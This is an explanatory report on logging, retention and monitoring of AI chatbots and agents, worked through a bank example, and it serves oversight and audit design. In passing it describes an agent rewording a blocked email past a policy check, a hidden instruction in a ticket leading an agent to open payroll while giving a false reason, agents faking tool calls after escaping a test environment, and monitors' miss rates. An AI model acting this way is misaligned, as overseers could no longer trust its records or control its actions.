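The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what an organisation does with personal data and how long it keeps them. Under purpose limitation, the bank must collect chat logs for specified purposes and may not reuse them for incompatible ones. If it keeps logs to check answers and investigate fraud, it can't simply search them for indebted customers to sell loans to. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to high-risk systems, and the chatbot is probably not one, so the bank probably can't use that rule to justify keeping chats.

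The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so the bank could keep anonymous summaries indefinitely. Anthropic checks its releases against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, whose test for anonymity is that nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or infer anything specific about an individual. In April 2026, OpenAI released a free-to-download model that finds and removes personal details such as names and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The bank could run it on its own logs, but a chat about a divorce and the sale of a particular farm might still identify the customer even with the names removed.

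Laboratories set their own periods within these laws. Anthropic's ordinary ones are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for consumers, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, for businesses:

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps them |
|---|---|
| **Consumer chats** | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| **Consumer chats that the user allows for training** | Up to five years, without identifying details |
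| **Business use through the programming interface (API)** | 30 days, unless the contract provides otherwise |
| **Chats flagged as breaking the rules** | Up to two years; risk scores up to seven years |
| **Feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and the data sent with it** | Five years |

Some businesses have contracts for "zero data retention", under which the laboratory keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that even these customers' conversations with its strongest models be kept for 30 days (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Its employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when a conversation is automatically flagged, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

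OpenAI decided to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's servers or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

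Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to check, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies, as The Stack reported. Security chiefs from large US banks helped define the requirements, including who holds the encryption keys and when a person may look at the data (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). The system entered public testing in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Until it is fully available, eligible customers can ask for temporary zero retention with the Fable models for internal use (Anthropic, *Covered Models*).

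Both designs make it harder for the laboratory to judge an alert. If OpenAI learns only that a customer triggered a serious cyber warning, it has to ask that customer for the evidence. An honest bank will probably help, but a customer that is itself the attacker will not.

### Should logs be kept for longer?

The main argument for retention is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic cites such attempts, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as reasons for its 30-day rule. The same reasoning supports a longer period, because a patient attacker can spread requests over months. Flags don't fully solve this, since they preserve only what the software detected at the time. If a laboratory discovers a new method of attack in December, it cannot check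 for earlier uses of that method in unflagged logs it deleted in October.

The bank also needs to keep old chats, as it does old loan scores, because a mistake may be discovered months later. If it has deleted the chats, it can neither confirm a customer's complaint nor find others who received the same wrong answer.

But a hacker could steal any stored conversation, an employee could misuse it, or a court could demand it. If 10% of the bank's conversations contained identifying details, as in Anthropic's sample, and each of its 100,000 daily answers came from a separate conversation, a 30-day log would hold 300,000 conversations with identifying details, and a one-year log would hold 3.65 million.

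Strict data retention can also drive customers away, and the laboratory can then no longer monitor their use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that several companies have limited their employees' use of the strongest models. Forlini's (2026) *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* describes more companies turning to open models, which they can run themselves.

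A single retention period for all data is therefore a poor compromise. The bank could keep answers about fees for as long as customers might rely on them, and delete chats about opening hours after a month. It could keep labels for a year to compare seasons, and anonymous totals indefinitely. This would work well for handling complaints but less well for detecting slow attacks, because a fraudster's questions may look as innocent as those about opening hours and be deleted with them.

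### Use that no log covers

A bank employee who pastes a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account leaves no entry in the bank's usage log. The chatbot's provider has a record but may not know that the user works for a bank. The bank can check for visits to chatbot websites on its own computers, but not on an employee's phone.

When a company builds an application on another company's model, each sees only part of how the model is used. A bank knows which customers use its chatbot, but the model's provider may see only 100,000 requests from one business. Unless the bank passes on a code for each user, the provider can't tell whether one person or 40 asked about identity checks. The bank can't see whether a fraudster using its chatbot is also testing other banks' chatbots. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing, including about incidents, among the problems that affect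 every kind of monitoring.

Published research on Claude has the same gap. Both the 2024 results and the 2026 studies left out business customers, so they mainly describe how individuals use Claude. Anthropic's 2024 safety runs included some business traffic, but not traffic from certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Developers have the least information about the use of models they release openly, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers without sending the developer any record. A bank that did this could still keep complete logs but would lose the provider's checks for misuse, while a fraudster would have no reason to keep logs. If a laboratory bans fraudsters and they switch to an open model, the laboratory's logs will show less misuse even if the fraud continues.

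## What must be recorded about an agent's actions?

A log of a chatbot's answers covers everything the chatbot did. The bank's IT agent also resets passwords, opens folders and restarts servers, and its closing message may be the least informative part of a run. The agent can write "Your password has been reset" whether it checked the employee's identity before the reset, after it or not at all. To tell these runs apart, the bank needs a trace that records every tool call, result and approval in order.

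Actions that are harmless individually can cause damage in sequence. A bank might allow its agent to read a confidential file and to send email outside the company, but an agent that does both in that order may leak the file. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary access controls miss such combinations because they check one request at a time.

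Other faults involve the agent's access to data. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll folder could get its contents by asking an agent that is. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who has less. An agent may also read data it doesn't need. If it opens a whole personnel file to find a job title and its answer contains only the title, a log of answers won't show the unnecessary access.

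The log should also include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to email customer information. A policy check blocks the message, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent fixed the problem or found a wording that got past the check.

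### The fields of a usable trace

For each run, the bank should record at least the following:

| Field | What the bank records | What it could not establish otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | The employee's request and the version of the agent's standing instructions | Whether the agent did what the employee asked |
| **Model and version** | The model requested, the model that answered, its settings and the version of the agent software | Whether an update caused a fault |
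| **Tool call and parameters** | The tool and the exact values sent to it | Which account, folder or record the agent touched |
| **Result** | What the tool returned, including errors and refusals | Whether the action took effect and what data the agent saw |
| **Approval** | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | Whether a person agreed to this action or to an earlier version of it |
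| **Identity** | The agent and the person it acted for | Who has to answer for the action |
| **Authority** | The permission used, who granted it and when it expires | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| **Time** | The start and end of each step, and its number in the run | Whether a check came before the action it was meant to control |

The model that answers a request can differ from the one requested, because a provider may send requests for a general model name to whichever version is current. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which describes a design from the software company JFrog, therefore includes a separate field for each in the session log. The trace should also record the version of the standing instructions, since a change of wording alone made Claude Code worse in April 2026.

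Here is a trace of the bank's agent resetting a password on 3 March 2027. The following facts apply to the whole run, R-48213. Employee E-2291 wrote, "I'm locked out after my holiday, please reset my password." The agent was helpdesk agent 07, using software version 3.2, version 14 of its standing instructions and a model version dated 12 January. The helpdesk manager had authorised it, until 30 June, to reset passwords for ordinary accounts but not administrators' accounts.

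| Time | Tool call and parameters | Result | Permission or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **09:14:02** | Ticket system: read ticket T-7741 | Reset request from E-2291 | May read tickets |
| **09:14:04** | Staff directory: look up role and status of E-2291 | Active; accounts clerk; not an administrator | May read role and status only |
| **09:14:07** | Identity check: send a prompt to the registered phone of E-2291 | Confirmed at 09:14:31 | Approval by E-2291 |
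| **09:14:33** | Account system: reset password of E-2291; temporary password valid for one hour | Done; password sent to registered phone | May reset ordinary accounts after an identity check |
| **09:14:35** | Ticket system: close T-7741 | Closed | May close tickets |

An auditor can check this run line by line. If the fourth call had named E-2219, the agent would have locked out a colleague, but its closing message would have been the same. If the reset had come at 09:14:20, the agent would have acted before the employee confirmed the request. The log omits the temporary password so that people who read the log can't use it.

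One missing field can make a whole class of audit checks inconclusive. When an auditor compares a record with a rule such as "no reset without an identity check", Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or there is too little information in the record to tell. If the log has no field for the identity check, the auditor can never tell, however many entries the bank keeps. An empty field is also ambiguous, because the check may not have happened or the software may have failed to record it. Logging the start and end of every check would help distinguish these cases, though Nian and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved.

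The trace also has to link to a record of people's earlier decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running, with which instructions and settings, and who approved it, but these facts are often scattered across configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose storing approvals and waivers in the same protected record as the technical changes. In the trace above, "version 14" is useful only if the bank can look up who wrote that version, tested it and approved its release.

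### Why the bank should sample whole runs

An organisation may save storage by keeping a random 10% of its log entries. That is enough to count errors on a web server, but it leaves few complete records of an agent's runs. If the software keeps each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it keeps all *k* steps of a run with probability *p*ᵏ. For the five-step password reset, that is 0.1⁵, or one run in 100,000. With 10,000 runs a day, the bank would get one complete trace about every ten days.

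If it kept every step of 10% of runs, it would store the same number of entries and have 1,000 complete traces a day. This helps even when a reviewer needs to see only two steps, such as an agent reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email. Sampling by run captures both steps in 10% of such runs, compared with 1% when sampling by step.

Sampling steps and then reviewing the runs they came from overrepresents long runs, because a run of 50 steps has ten times as many chances of selection as a run of five. Long runs probably fail more often, so the bank would overestimate its failure rate unless it corrected for run length.

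When a run touches several systems, they must all keep records of the same runs. The bank can ensure this by numbering each run at the start and having every system apply the same rule, such as keeping runs whose number ends in 7. But nobody knows at the start whether a run will fail. To apply a rule such as "keep every run in which a tool refused a request", the bank has to hold all the steps in temporary storage until the run ends.

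Storage is seldom a good reason to discard runs. If a trace takes up 100 kilobytes, a day's runs fill one gigabyte. Reviewers' time is far scarcer, so the bank should normally record every run and have them read a sample. Some harm also develops over several runs, such as when an agent opens a folder for an employee on Monday and exports its contents on Thursday. To see the pattern, a reviewer needs all the runs for that employee or folder, which requires the bank to have kept them.

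### Agent identity and delegated authority

If an agent works through an employee's login, its log entries look like the employee's own. Singapore's agent framework, from IMDA, therefore recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. It also recommends that organisations tie this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, issue all identities from one central system, and record the capacity in which an agent acts. An auditor would treat restarting a server on a schedule differently from restarting it because an engineer asked, even if the command is the same.

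Under the framework, an agent's permissions should cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or at the end of the session, and not pass to anyone else. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and the organisation should record each delegation clearly.

Tallam turns the same idea into a calculation. At every handover the new party may receive less authority than the previous one had, and never more. An agent's effective authority is then the set of permissions that everybody in the chain has:

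effective authority = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Here *A*₁ is what the person may do, the later terms are what each agent may do, and ∩ means the permissions they have in common. Suppose a manager may share 12 folders, and the IT agent may change access to 400, including 10 of those 12. The IT agent hands the job to a second agent restricted to marketing folders. Three of the 10 are marketing folders, so the second agent may change access to only those three. If the system checked only the last caller, as many systems do, the second agent could open every marketing folder in the bank for anyone who asked.

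In tests, the part of Tallam's software that makes these decisions reduced authority correctly in every trial and took less than 10 microseconds per decision. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents. The calculation also requires an up-to-date list of everyone's permissions, which many large organisations lack.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are poorly suited to agents. Most assign fixed permissions and assume one individual per login, but an agent may serve several people with different rights or start other agents. Until better systems exist, the bank can at least record the whole chain in each trace, from the employee to the first agent, the second agent and the tool.

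### Runs that span several agents and firms

Suppose a bank employee reports a broken laptop, and the bank's agent passes the request to a repair company's agent, which looks up the warranty and orders a part. The bank's log ends with the handover, and the repair company's log begins with a request from "the bank", without showing which employee made it. If the part goes to the wrong address, neither firm can reconstruct what happened from its own log.

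A shared run number solves the simplest part of this problem. Each system passes the number on with its requests and records it with its own log entries, so an investigator can join the logs. Kainan and Hershman's format also has an optional field for the session that started the current one. Investigators can use this field to rebuild the tree of agents, though branches may be missing where it was left blank. Timestamps alone don't reliably show the order of entries, because if the replying firm's clock runs two seconds slow, its reply may appear to come before the question.

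The firms also have to agree on what they will hand over. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to work with partial information because no single organisation controls every stage of a language model's life cycle. Nian and colleagues say it is still an open problem how several parties that each hold part of a trace could reach a joint verdict without any one of them seeing everything. For now, the bank would need a contract requiring the repair company to keep its entries for as long as the bank keeps its own and to hand them over after an incident.

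Memory creates a similar gap inside one firm. If the agent saves notes from one employee's run and uses them in another's, a run from a month earlier may be the cause of an action. The trace should therefore include what the agent read from memory and which run saved it.

### Protecting the record from changes

An IT agent may have administrator rights on the very server that stores its log. A faulty run could then delete its own evidence, and so could an intruder or an embarrassed employee. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels:

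- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** the system only adds entries and does not allow deletion or reordering.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries, so that a change to one breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3:** a digital signature also lets outsiders verify the record without trusting the system that produced it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

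fingerprint *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Suppose somebody alters the third entry of the password trace so that the employee appears to have confirmed the request. The third fingerprint will no longer match its entry. If the forger recalculates that fingerprint, the fourth will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from the third entry onwards and leave a valid chain. Cutting off the last 20 entries also leaves a valid chain. To detect both kinds of tampering, the bank can send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries every few minutes to a separate system, where neither the agent nor its administrators can change them, and check each later copy of the log against those saved values. Signatures offer similar protection as long as the agent cannot access the signing key.

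None of this makes a record complete or true. Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced an unaltered file. The signer may have left out a step, and a signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file. They propose a gate that refuses to release an agent's code if the evidence is missing, so deleting the file would block the release. Their paper describes this design but does not report it in operation.

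Where the bank records a call also matters. Software inside the agent's own program can capture prompts and local steps, but a fault in that program may also affect the log. A proxy, a separate program that calls must pass through, is harder for the agent to influence but misses anything that takes another route. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The bank should therefore compare the agent's log with the logs of the ticket system, the directory and the servers, and find the reason for any reset that appears in one but not another.

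A log that nobody can alter may conflict with a duty to erase personal data. One solution is to put only a fingerprint of the sensitive text into the chain and store the text elsewhere. The bank can later delete the text without breaking the chain, and until then it can use the fingerprint to verify that nobody has changed the text. Short data, such as employee numbers, need a random value added before the fingerprint is calculated, because otherwise anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and find the match.

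### OpenTelemetry and other common formats

Logs from different suppliers are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things. The main attempt at a common vocabulary is from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for the records that software produces while it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model's reply or a tool call. Spans that share a trace ID form a tree.

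OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered and the amount of text processed. Prompts, replies and standing instructions are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone switches them on, and according to the document they may contain personal data. Leaving them out by default is sensible for privacy, but a bank that keeps the default may find after an incident that it has the length of the agent's reply without the text.

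The agent conventions contain no field for an approval or for the authority behind an action. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* attributes this to the intended user, a developer who needs to trace a fault to a particular build. An auditor has no field that shows who authorised the agent or within what limits. Kainan and Hershman's format comes closer to the auditor's needs because it requires the name of an accountable owner, but the names of human reviewers are optional. Its worked example is software development.

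OpenTelemetry's vocabulary is still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for TrueFoundry, a company that sells monitoring software, reports that they were still marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August. The new repository also covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and includes a method for passing the trace number across that connection. Wang advises companies to stay on one version and test it against their own systems. The bank could adopt the format now, turn on content recording where its privacy rules allow, and add its own fields for approval, identity and authority.

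### What tests of recording and recovery found

*Auditable Agents* presents three sets of results, all from tools its own researchers built. One is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan reported 617 security problems and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

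These figures are limited evidence about logging. The software looked for security flaws, not missing log fields, and placed only 134 of its findings in the highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce a trustworthy record. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of a run someone could reconstruct from each project's logs. They also examined no commercial products.

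The second test measured delay. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. The five calls of a password reset would take about a twentieth of a second longer, while a language model typically needs between one and 30 seconds for a single reply, so the delay is a poor reason for not keeping a protected trace.

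Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the bank's 10,000 daily runs averaged five calls each, that rate would mean 600 false alarms a day and would disturb about 6% of runs. The estimate is based on only six errors, so the true number of daily false alarms could plausibly be between 200 and 1,300. The 48 successes also don't prove that Aegis stops every attack. The researchers chose the attacks by hand, but even if they had drawn them at random from all those the bank might face, a miss rate of 6% would still be plausible.

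The third set of experiments tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. Implicit execution tracing uses a secret key to slightly shift each agent's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the key can look for later. In tests with four to six agents working on one text, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of their contributions, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

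In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, the method's attribution rate was much lower, at 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is much too unreliable for deciding which supplier has to pay for the damage. The method must also be running before the incident, and only the model's operator can shift its choice of words, so a bank that rents its model would depend on the provider. Above all, the method identifies who wrote a text but cannot show whether the agent reset an account at 09:14:33, whether anyone had approved the reset, or whether somebody later changed the log.

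Results from Nian and colleagues show that keeping a detailed, protected record adds little technical overhead. They did not combine the three tools in one deployed system and run an audit from the first action to a verdict, so how often such a record would settle a real dispute remains untested.

### Should the trace include the agent's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can explain mistakes that the actions alone do not. IMDA describes a test by Google and several Singapore agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated passing on everything it had received as a requirement. The two errors need different corrections to the agent's instructions.

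An agent's written reasoning is also output from the model, and it may not reflect what drove the action. Suppose a ticket sent to a bank's agent contains a hidden sentence telling it to open the payroll folder. The agent opens the folder and writes that the employee needs it for a quarterly report. A reviewer who reads only that explanation will find a sensible motive. The bank can test this better by running the same task several times in a safe copy of the system, with and without the hidden sentence. If the agent opens the folder only when the sentence is there, the bank has found the cause, even if the agent's reasoning gives a different one.

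The risk is greatest where reviewers depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, lets an agent handle 60% of its IT tickets, including password resets, without an engineer. The agent produces a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but a bank that resets a password for an intruder cannot take back what the intruder copies before the password is changed again. The bank's reviewers would therefore have to compare the agent's reasoning with the phone confirmation and the account system's log.

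Reasoning text also adds to the personal data in a trace, since the agent may repeat a sick note or a salary while working out what to do. The bank could label this text as the model's own explanation and store it separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner. The reasoning can help staff decide where to look, but it should never count as proof that the agent followed a rule. If it includes the words "identity confirmed" but the trace contains no reply from the employee's phone, the auditor should treat the identity check as missing.

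## How much checking is worth its cost?

Recording all 10,000 of the IT agent's daily runs costs the bank very little, but paying people $2 a run to read them would cost $20,000 a day. A check is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average. Most individual answers and runs are too safe or too minor to justify a person's time, so software should do most of the checking, and staff should focus on cases where a mistake is likely or would be very expensive.

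According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and named long agent tasks as a particular strain.

### What a check costs

Storage is the smallest expense. The bank would pay about $11 a month to keep a full year of traces, at one gigabyte a day and an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month.

Providers charge for a model judge by the number of tokens, or word fragments, it reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens for each chatbot answer, including the fee table, and writes 100. Grading all 100,000 answers would then cost $500 a day with Sonnet or $25 with Haiku, and half as much if the bank didn't need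 the results at once.

Traces can cost far more to judge than single answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost per trace by multiplying the number of tokens the judge reads and writes by their respective prices. In a 50-step run, a judge that rereads everything so far at each step reads about 25 times as much as one that reads each step only once. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, and with Sonnet 5.5 the discount is 95%.

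Using a smaller model is a riskier way to save money. In the same benchmark, judges that worked through a trace in sequence kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on one kind of misuse, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On another kind, the AUC of the best version of this method fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest model.

People are much more expensive. US employers paid an average of $49.46 per hour worked in June 2026, including benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that rate, $2 buys about two and a half minutes of work. A security specialist would cost more, but good tools can shorten the work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant cut the time people took to check court cases in which the defendant had not responded by over 25% and raised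 their accuracy by 6%.

Waiting for a review can cost more than the review itself. If an employee is locked out and can't work for the ten minutes it takes someone to approve a password reset, the bank loses about $8 of paid time.

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the alarm triggers. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model checks the coding agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If a false alarm at the bank froze an employee's account, the employee could lose hours of work.

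### When a check pays for itself

The basic rule is to check a case when:

chance of failure × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > price of the check

Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches 80% of harmful runs, and each review costs $2. If catching a harmful run avoids a $10,000 loss, a review is worth 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $0.80 on average, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even when the avoided loss is $25,000, and at $100,000 each review is worth $8.

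A check may prevent only a small part of a loss. If an intruder copies files overnight and a reviewer reads the run the next morning, withdrawing access might save only $20,000 of a $100,000 loss. The review would then be worth $1.60. Approval in advance could save the full amount, which would make the check worth $8, but if it also delayed an employee by ten minutes, it would cost about $10. With that delay, advance approval is worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds about $128,000.

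*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that must decide whether to act or ask a person. It weighs the person's time against the cost of an error and treats the person's preference as the right answer. At $2 per question and $100,000 per error, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 50,000. If the person catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to one in 40,000.

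Such small chances are hard to measure. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 runs without finding a harmful one to show that the failure rate was below one in 40,000. At $2 per run, that would cost $240,000. The bank will often have to rely on a rough estimate of the failure rate, and it should consider a pessimistic one too.

The rule can also guide how long a reviewer should spend checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the reviewer is less likely to find an error with each extra minute. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is about four minutes at an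 error rate of 2% and about 12 minutes at 10%.

In this model, trusting a system too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes that only 1% do, the worker saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but loses about 34 minutes net after later repairs. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor would waste only seven minutes. Lijo also tested overtrust on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

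### What the rule leaves out

The rule values each case separately, so it leaves out what the bank can learn from a failure. Suppose an outdated web page makes the chatbot give 100 customers a day the wrong fee, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. Under the rule, reading one random answer is worth 1/1,000 × 0.8 × $50, or four cents, far less than the $2 a review costs. But the fault costs $5,000 a day until somebody corrects the page. A daily sample of 1,000 answers costs $2,000 and would almost certainly expose the fault within a week.

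Checks can also deter misuse. An employee who knows that someone reads a share of all folder requests is less likely to ask the agent for a colleague's payroll file. The count of failures caught doesn't include this benefit. The bank should check some low-value requests at random, or employees may learn which ones nobody checks.

The bank will check too little if it counts only its own losses in the calculation. A customer who repays a mortgage early on the chatbot's wrong advice may lose $400 and never complain. A rejected loan applicant may lose a home while the bank loses only a little interest. The loss in the formula should include harm to people outside the firm, although the bank has a financial reason to leave it out. Regulators may therefore require checks that a firm would not consider worthwhile based on its own calculation.

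Averages also don't show how large a single loss could be. A bank may survive 1,000 losses of $10,000 but not one loss of $10 million, even though the totals are equal. It should pay more than the formula gives to prevent a loss that could ruin it.

### Fixed rules, a model judge and a person

The bank can spend less by checking runs in tiers. A fixed rule screens every run, a model judge reviews the runs that the rule cannot clear, and a person reviews only the runs that the judge flags. For example, the rule might clear any run that only read a ticket and send the judge any run that changed payroll access.

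In the tests for *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps without a model. The judge cost $0.0003 per step. If the bank's 10,000 daily runs averaged five steps each, the rules would cut its daily bill for such a judge from $15 to about $4. That saving is so small that the bank might as well have the judge check every step, though rules would save more with a more expensive judge.

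A model judge can also catch harmful actions that fixed rules miss. On a set of 630 actions, *AgentTrust* (2026) found that fixed rules alone missed 6.1% of harmful actions. Adding a model judge reduced that to 0.9%, and the false positive rate stayed at 2.1%.

However, a tier that reviews only flagged cases cannot catch anything the earlier tier missed. If the rule passes on 95% of harmful runs, the judge flags 90% of those, and the person stops 80% of the runs the judge flags, the bank stops only about 68% of harmful runs. The early tiers should therefore flag too much rather than too little.

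Anthropic designed auto mode this way. Fixed rules allow safe actions such as reading a file. A fast model filter then gives a yes-or-no answer on each remaining action, erring towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons before it answers. After repeated blocks, a person takes over.

In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also increased the share of real dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

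Staff should still read some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary reviews brought 25 to the target. Even when the AI caught all of those errors, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some types of error. This was a simulation, but any bank that reads only its judge's flags would also miss the errors its judge cannot detect.

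### False alarms when harmful runs are rare

Suppose one of the IT agent's 10,000 daily runs is harmful and the judge has a false positive rate of 1%. The judge will wrongly flag about 100 harmless runs a day. If it catches 80% of harmful runs, only about one alarm in 125 is real.

Flagging makes human review much more worthwhile because a flagged run is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. If a harmful run causes a $10,000 loss, reading a flagged run is worth about $63, compared with $0.80 for a random run. Reading all the flagged runs costs about $200 a day.

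Even a rate of 0.4% would produce 200 false alarms a day if it applied to each action and runs averaged five actions.

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) measured how much the detection rate falls when fixed rules decide which actions a model checks. They replayed 149 recorded runs of simulated office work, 81 of them harmful, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. When the model checked every action, it detected 81.5% of harmful runs and used an average of 47,800 tokens per run. When it checked only the actions the rules selected, it detected 72.8% and used 14,600 tokens, and its false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%.

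The full check costs about seven cents per run and the selective one just over two cents, at Anthropic's prices and with the paper's mix of tokens. The table applies these results to the bank, assuming one harmful run a day, $2 per human review and reviewers who stop 80% of the harmful runs they read.

| Approach | Model cost per day | False alarms per day | Human review per day | Total per day | Break-even loss per harmful run |
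|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People read every run** | None | None assumed | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| **Model checks every action; people read alarms** | $700 | 1,180 | $2,360 | $3,060 | $4,700 |
| **Rules select actions for the model; people read alarms** | $230 | 590 | $1,180 | $1,410 | $2,400 |

In both automated approaches, human review of false alarms costs more than the tokens. Moving from the selective check to the full one would add about $1,650 a day and stop seven more of every 100 harmful runs. The extra cost would be worthwhile only if a harmful run caused a loss of more than about $24,000.

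These figures could be far off for a real bank. More than half of the test runs were harmful, so 59 of the selective check's 63 alarms were right. At the bank, the same rates would make only about one alarm in 800 right. The 5.9% false positive rate comes from four mistakes in 68 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 14%. On a separate validation set, the same check wrongly flagged 24.2% of harmless runs. That rate would give the bank 2,400 false alarms a day.

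The detection rates also depend partly on refusals, because Zhang and colleagues counted an alarm whenever the provider's safety filter refused to let the judge process a trace. Of the selective check's 59 detections, 14 rested only on a refusal. If the filter had refused nothing, the selective check's detection rate would have been at least 55.6%, and the full check's at least 64.2%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but the bank should count refusals separately because their number can change when the provider updates its filter.

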